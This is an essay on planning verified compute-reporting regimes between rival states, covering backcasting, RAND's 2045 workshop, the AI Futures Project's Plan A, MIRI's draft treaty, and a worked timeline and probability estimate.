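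IFP requires that its own proposals not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. It points out that doing nothing could concentrate power too. A company that automates its research in secret may develop models far ahead of anything the public or the government has seen, and compute reports are one of the few ways for outsiders to notice. The best protection against misuse is probably to separate the functions, so that one office collects reports and another imposes penalties, and a provider need not cut off a customer without a court order. This separation would slow the response, which matters if a dangerous training run is already under way.

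Small firms object that large companies can afford compliance staff and they cannot. The threshold again mostly resolves this objection for developers, because any developer that can pay $140 million for a training run can also afford the roughly two months of one employee's time that the draft American rule would have taken each year.

Small compute providers have a better case for exemption. A system for checking customers' identities and classifying their work would cost a company with 2,000 chips nearly as much to set up as one with 200,000. A customer who rented all 2,000 H100s would also need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could excuse such a provider from monitoring workloads but still require it to report how many chips it owns and who rents most of them. The provider would file one form a year, and the regulator could use these forms to notice if the same customer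 were renting 2,000 chips from each of 20 small providers.

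## Planning backward from a working regime

Verified compute reporting needs institutions and equipment that mostly do not exist yet, so a government that wanted it would have to choose what to build first. Backcasting is one way to choose. The planner starts from a desired future, asks what must have been true just before it, and repeats the question until the answers are things somebody could do now.

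### Backcasting and assumption-based planning

John Robinson described backcasting in 1982 as a way of studying energy policy. Schroeder, a novelist who also runs planning exercises, writes in the practical introduction *Backcasting* that planners had probably used the idea earlier.

Energy is a good example of why someone might plan backward. Suppose a country's electricity demand is growing by 7% a year. A forecaster extends the trend and predicts that demand will double in about ten years, so the utility doubles its generating capacity. It then has plenty of electricity to sell, which encourages people to use more, so the forecast helps cause the growth it predicted. A backcaster might start from a future in which the country uses no more electricity in 30 years than it does today, without claiming that this is likely, and ask what buildings, appliances and prices it would require.

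The AI Futures Project, a research organisation headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has both forecast forward from the present and planned backward from a desired outcome. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. It starts with the first few months and continues period by period to an ending that was not chosen in advance. A year later, the organisation published a plan that leads to an ending it wants.

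Open-ended scenarios are another approach. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, explores what would happen if, for example, AI developed slowly and in many places, or open systems got out of control. A government can test a policy against several such futures without wanting any of them or working out how to get there.

In Schroeder's backcasting method, a group sets an end state and a deadline, and describes how that future differs from the present. It asks which actions and circumstances come immediately before the end state, then what comes before those, and continues in small steps back to today. Planners should then mark the assumptions the whole chain depends on.

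Schroeder has found that groups disagree about what success means, use the same word for different things, and skip steps. A group working on compute could easily do all three. One member might take "verified" to mean that a company's auditor has read its logs, while another might take it to mean that a rival state's engineers have repeated part of the training. Getting from the first to the second would take several years of work. In his own backcast, on the future of democracy, Schroeder also found that the steps could be taken in more than one order, so a planner has to work out which conditions depend on others.

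Backcasting produces a list of things that must go right. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, prepares for the possibility that some of them won't. The planner looks for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and "vulnerable" (they could turn out false during the plan's lifetime). For each one, the planner identifies a warning sign to watch for, prepares a fallback and, where possible, acts to make the assumption more likely to hold.

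The American reporting duty of 2023 would have benefited from this kind of planning, because it depended on the next president keeping the executive order behind it. The Republican platform of July 2024 gave a clear warning by promising to repeal that order. The obvious fallback was an act of Congress, but nobody had one ready when President Trump revoked the order six months later.

### A workshop on the year 2045

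RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, tried backcasting on AI governance at a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) worried that AI might change society so much that participants would struggle to imagine the result. They added history to make the discussion more realistic and to show how different another period can be.

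The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They received two pleasant scenarios set in 2045. In one, a highly decentralised society uses an AI tool to run direct democracy at every level. In the other, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who haven't. The participants also received three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that replaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on monopolies.

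The organisers then asked the participants to explain how the world had reached each future. They had to identify the key actions taken between 2025 and 2030, the consequences, and the surprises that helped or got in the way. They discussed monopoly in the AI industry, more flexible regulation, and international cooperation to avoid a patchwork of rules.

These suggestions are very general, and a group of policy experts could probably have made them without starting in 2045. The organisers called the event a pilot. Most participants had some connection with RAND or the institute, and no second group worked without the history, so nobody can tell how much the history contributed. Lempert and colleagues recommend more detailed scenarios, more varied participants and a design that could measure how much the history helps. They also think participants should write the scenarios, which seems right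 because people who are given a finished utopia don't have to argue about what they want.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. *Plan A* predicts that companies will build AI smarter than people in every way within one to ten years, and argues that the current race to build it could kill everyone or leave a tiny group in control. It describes a future in which governments delay this "superintelligence" until 2040.

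In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. A reader's summary, hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the first stages:

1. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world pauses new training runs. Data centres stay open, and inspectors probably check that they are doing only inference.
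3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". The leading companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the later stages take up most of the 2030s. AI grows quickly at first. In the middle of the decade, governments hold it at about the level of a human genius while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Companies then put millions of these systems to work.

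Compute declarations come first because every later step depends on knowing where the chips are. Plan A would put at least 98.5% of China's AI chips in "whitesites", data centres that are open to inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. If China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, up to 42,000 H100-equivalents (1.5%) could remain outside these sites. At 40% utilisation, that many could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks.

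The plan therefore tolerates a fairly large hidden cluster. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion, the project's side argues that this is acceptable because a secret project would have only about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. They add that the project would have trouble staying hidden and could not easily use the legal AI systems for its research, because others would be monitoring those systems.

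### What the critics found

Better algorithms could close a 30-fold gap in compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling 3x a year, a secret project could match what the leading labs did before the deal in about three years, or in about two if it falls 6x a year. Total research transparency makes this worse, because the secret project can read everything the legal companies discover.

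The project tries to limit the problem by slowing algorithmic progress and getting most of its improvement from extra chips, because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but can't copy a million chips. This is sensible, but it depends on governments being able to slow research that anyone with a few chips can do.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He would restrict the spread of research findings, much as the United States restricts publication about military radar. Another commenter thinks this danger is small because about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale, a figure close to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation from small experiments. Someone replying from the project's side says secrecy would have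 some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims.

Secrecy would also create a verification problem. Another participant pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out. A chip registry would do little to help either government detect this.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the opposite concern, that there would be too much compute. Under the plan, countries keep building data centres for years while limiting what the chips may be used for. If the deal then collapsed, whoever held the chips could set an enormous number of AI systems to work on improving AI. Forethought points out that the importance of this risk depends on what you expect without a deal. For someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely anyway, the extra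 danger is small. For someone who puts it at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow, the deal could make things much worse.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China could then disable American compute if it caught the United States cheating. A deal does need some such penalty, but this one requires Congress and the American AI companies to agree to build the country's most valuable industrial assets next to its main rival. Their agreement is much harder to imagine than any of the verification technology.

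Supporters call the arrangement "trustless" because neither side would have to rely on the other's good intentions. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it would still require a good deal of trust. Both sides would have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections, reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The contributor's blog post puts the verification technology one to two years away, which is compatible with that assessment only if somebody starts the missing work soon.

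*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of a deal because it explains in detail how each government would see the other's compute and how each could destroy it, but has no real procedures for making decisions.

This gap matters for reporting because somebody has to interpret the evidence, and that person may have reasons to prefer one answer. When a developer's figure implies 23% utilisation, they must decide whether reinforcement learning explains it or the developer is lying. A minister who has staked a career on the agreement will be tempted to accept a weak explanation. The project's account of how the deal could fail includes cases where the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies or leaders underestimate the risks.

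Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. That is a fair comment on how likely the plan is, but the project says it is recommending this future, not predicting it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable under "scenario scrutiny", his term for working out in detail how a plan would be carried out and what would happen next. This has already been useful here because it gave critics specific steps to attack. But the scenario puts the least scrutiny on the step its critics doubt most, because it assumes that governments adopt the plan.

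### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence until it could go ahead safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would do the monitoring. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold the United States set in 2023. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility.

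A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the low limit leaves some margin for algorithms to improve. But the cluster would draw about 22 kilowatts, the same as one ordinary street charger for electric cars, so nobody could find it by satellite or from its use of grid electricity. The draft therefore relies on tracking chips through the supply chain. It also expresses doubt that searching for secret data centres would work well, because distributed training increasingly lets many small sites act as one.

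The AI Futures Project's Plan A keeps adding compute and makes research public, while MIRI's draft limits training and would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Despite these different aims, both need a nearly complete chip registry and a way to check what declared chips are doing.

Only the RAND workshop is presented as backcasting. Plan A is much like backcasting, because it begins with an outcome its authors want and fills in the years between, but they call their method scenario scrutiny and tell the story forwards. MIRI's draft is less like backcasting, because it specifies the end state in legal detail but contains little about how governments would come to sign it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

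### A backcast for a smaller goal

Both of these plans aim to control AI development. Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, have a much narrower goal. When either declares a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the other should be able to confirm within 60 days that the run took place at the declared site and that the declared compute total is right to within 30%. They do not try to find undeclared runs, and neither has to limit its AI development.

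In the year before the regime works, the two states would have to check real runs in a trial without penalties. Until they do, they cannot know how often an honestly reported run fails its check. The trial needs trained inspectors, equipment in the declared data centres, and laws that require companies to report and to let inspectors in.

Governments have to sign an agreement on access, disputes and withdrawal before anybody installs equipment. They would be unwise to sign before trying to defeat the equipment themselves, so it must already work on a large cluster by then. So far, however, the largest experiments in detecting hidden training have used eight chips. The agreement and the domestic laws also need a shared rule for what counts as training compute.

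The chain has now reached work that could begin today. The times in the table are illustrative guesses, not forecasts. "First" means that the condition cannot start until the earlier ones are complete.

| Condition | What has to come first | Years | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared rule for counting compute | Nothing | 1 | Year 1 |
| Laws in both countries that make companies report and admit inspectors | The counting rule | 2 | Year 3 |
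| Equipment that works on a large cluster | Nothing | 2 | Year 2 |
| Both governments have tried to defeat the equipment and accept it | Working equipment | 2 | Year 4 |
| A signed agreement on access, disputes and withdrawal | The counting rule and accepted equipment | 1 | Year 5 |
| Trained inspectors, installed equipment and a completed trial | The laws and the agreement | 1 | Year 6 |

Meeting the six conditions one after another would take nine years. Lawyers can draft laws while engineers build sensors, so the minimum time is the length of the longest chain of conditions that depend on each other. That chain runs from working equipment through joint testing and the agreement to the trial, and takes six years. A one-year delay in the equipment would therefore delay the whole regime by a year, while the laws could be two years late without delaying anything.

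Equipment that both governments accept takes four of the six years, longer than any other part. Harack and colleagues estimated a few years of serious effort for a secure facility and data-centre hardware, so four is plausible. But if the Plan A contributor is right that the technology needs only one to two years, including testing, the regime would take four years whether the technology took one year or two. The laws would then be at least as big an obstacle as the technology.

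The least reliable entry is the single year allowed for reaching the agreement. Experts on nuclear test bans worked together for two decades before governments signed a comprehensive treaty. The American and Chinese governments might need only months if both badly wanted an agreement, but preparation would not produce one unless both did.

Working backward also shows that the two governments need a smaller political agreement before joint testing starts in year 2, three years before the full agreement is complete. Each has to let the other's engineers handle the equipment, and the American government would have to find a way to do this under its own export controls. It could hold the tests in a third country.

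The choice of goal also affects what engineers should build. Plan A would begin with equipment that proves a data centre is doing only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in this approach and warns against putting most of the effort into it. Checking training is arguably harder, but it lets some training continue. Funders who paid only for inference checks could end up with equipment that cannot confirm a declared training run.

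Finally, algorithms would have improved for six years by the time the regime began, so the agreement would need a procedure for revising its threshold.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being met. Most planners would be happy with 80%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six are met is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 26%

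For the whole regime to have an 80% chance of working, each condition would need about a 96% chance of being met. Backcasting is useful to optimists mainly because it shows that a plan can look sensible at every step and still be likely to fail.

The calculation can mislead pessimists too, because conditions like these are not independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that both leaders are committed to the project. If they are, each condition has a 95% chance, because money and permissions arrive when needed. If they aren't, each has only a 35% chance. Every condition then still has an 80% chance overall:

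0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

But the chance of meeting all six is now

0.75 × 0.95^6 + 0.25 × 0.35^6 ≈ 55%

Meeting one condition suggests that the leaders are committed, which makes the others more likely to be met. In the extreme case, where the conditions are either all met or all missed, the chance of meeting them all is the full 80%.

Conditions can also work against each other. A sensor that records more detail is more likely to catch a false declaration, but the inspected state is less likely to accept it. If detection and acceptance each have an 80% chance, but every gain in one brings an equal loss in the other, the chance of getting both may be well below the 64% that independence would give. With six conditions at 80% each, the chance of meeting all of them could in principle be anything from zero to 80%. It is safer to multiply the probabilities of each condition given that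 all the earlier ones have been met.

The result also depends on how many conditions the planner divides the work into. Splitting the same plan into 12 conditions, each still given an 80% chance, would lower the result to 7%. The calculation also leaves out fallbacks. If each condition had a fallback with a 50% chance of working when the first attempt failed, its chance would rise from 80% to 90%, and the chance for the whole regime would rise from 26% to 53%.

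These figures show how much the regime depends on each condition and on the links between them. They aren't evidence that the regime will or won't happen, because the 80% was invented. The method also doesn't show whether the goal is a good one. Someone who thinks a country should keep its largest training runs secret from its rivals can accept every step of this backcast and still oppose the regime.

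### Warning signs and fallbacks

Under the six conditions lie assumptions about how governments and companies will behave. The ones below are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers still use a few large sites for training | A leading model trained across many small sites, or below the threshold | Lower the threshold and declare chip stocks as well |
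| Each government will let the other's engineers take the equipment apart | One side insists on sealed components | Each side builds its own device from a shared design |
| Reporting laws survive a change of government | A leading candidate promises repeal | Write the same duty into export licences and government contracts |
| False alarms stay rare on large clusters | The rate rises when tests move from eight chips to 1,000 | Use sensors only to choose sites, and repeat samples of the work |
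| Neither side uses inspections mainly to spy | Inspectors keep asking for data unrelated to the declared run | Limit them to fixed questions with yes-or-no answers |
| Both leaders still want the arrangement in year 6 | Sessions of the AI dialogue are cancelled, or the trade truce lapses | Keep engineers in contact and continue declarations without inspections |

A warning sign is useful only if someone is responsible for watching for it and can act on it. The European Commission would see the first sign, a leading model below 10^26 FLOP, because its own threshold is lower, but it would not be a party to this agreement. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance who would tell them and what would happen next.

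Fallbacks also take time to prepare. If the leaders fell out in year 5 and the agreement failed, the two states could keep exchanging declarations only if each already had a law requiring its companies to report. That is a reason to pass the laws early, even though the timetable leaves two years to spare.

Kokotajlo has moved towards a similar order. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. A reporting law would be easier to start with than a slowdown, because it wouldn't require American companies to give up any of their lead.

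### What could begin now

The counting rule and the equipment are the two conditions in the backcast that have no prerequisites. Plan A, MIRI's draft and a purely domestic regime would also require both. Overlap like this is one of the main reasons Lempert and colleagues give for imagining desirable futures, because people who disagree about which future is best may still find near-term policies that suit several futures.

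The counting rule is the less demanding of the two. The European Commission has already written one, so American and Chinese officials could begin by applying it to the same published training run and comparing their totals. The work might take a few people several months, and they would not have to disclose anything about their own countries' models.

The next step for the equipment is a test on 1,000 chips or more, with people paid to try to cheat it. Harack and colleagues expect near-term research to improve the prospects of later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns. Delay would also limit governments' options. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. If governments wanted to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and send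 inspectors, whereas with working tools they could let the same data centres keep serving customers.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress plan by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends only steps that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arrive. The counting rule easily meets that standard, since regulators already need one for existing laws. Testing on a large cluster costs more, but cloud companies could use the same instruments to find stolen or misused computing time. Putting the national stock of AI chips in Mongolia would not meet the standard, and a planner can leave that decision until much later in the sequence of steps.
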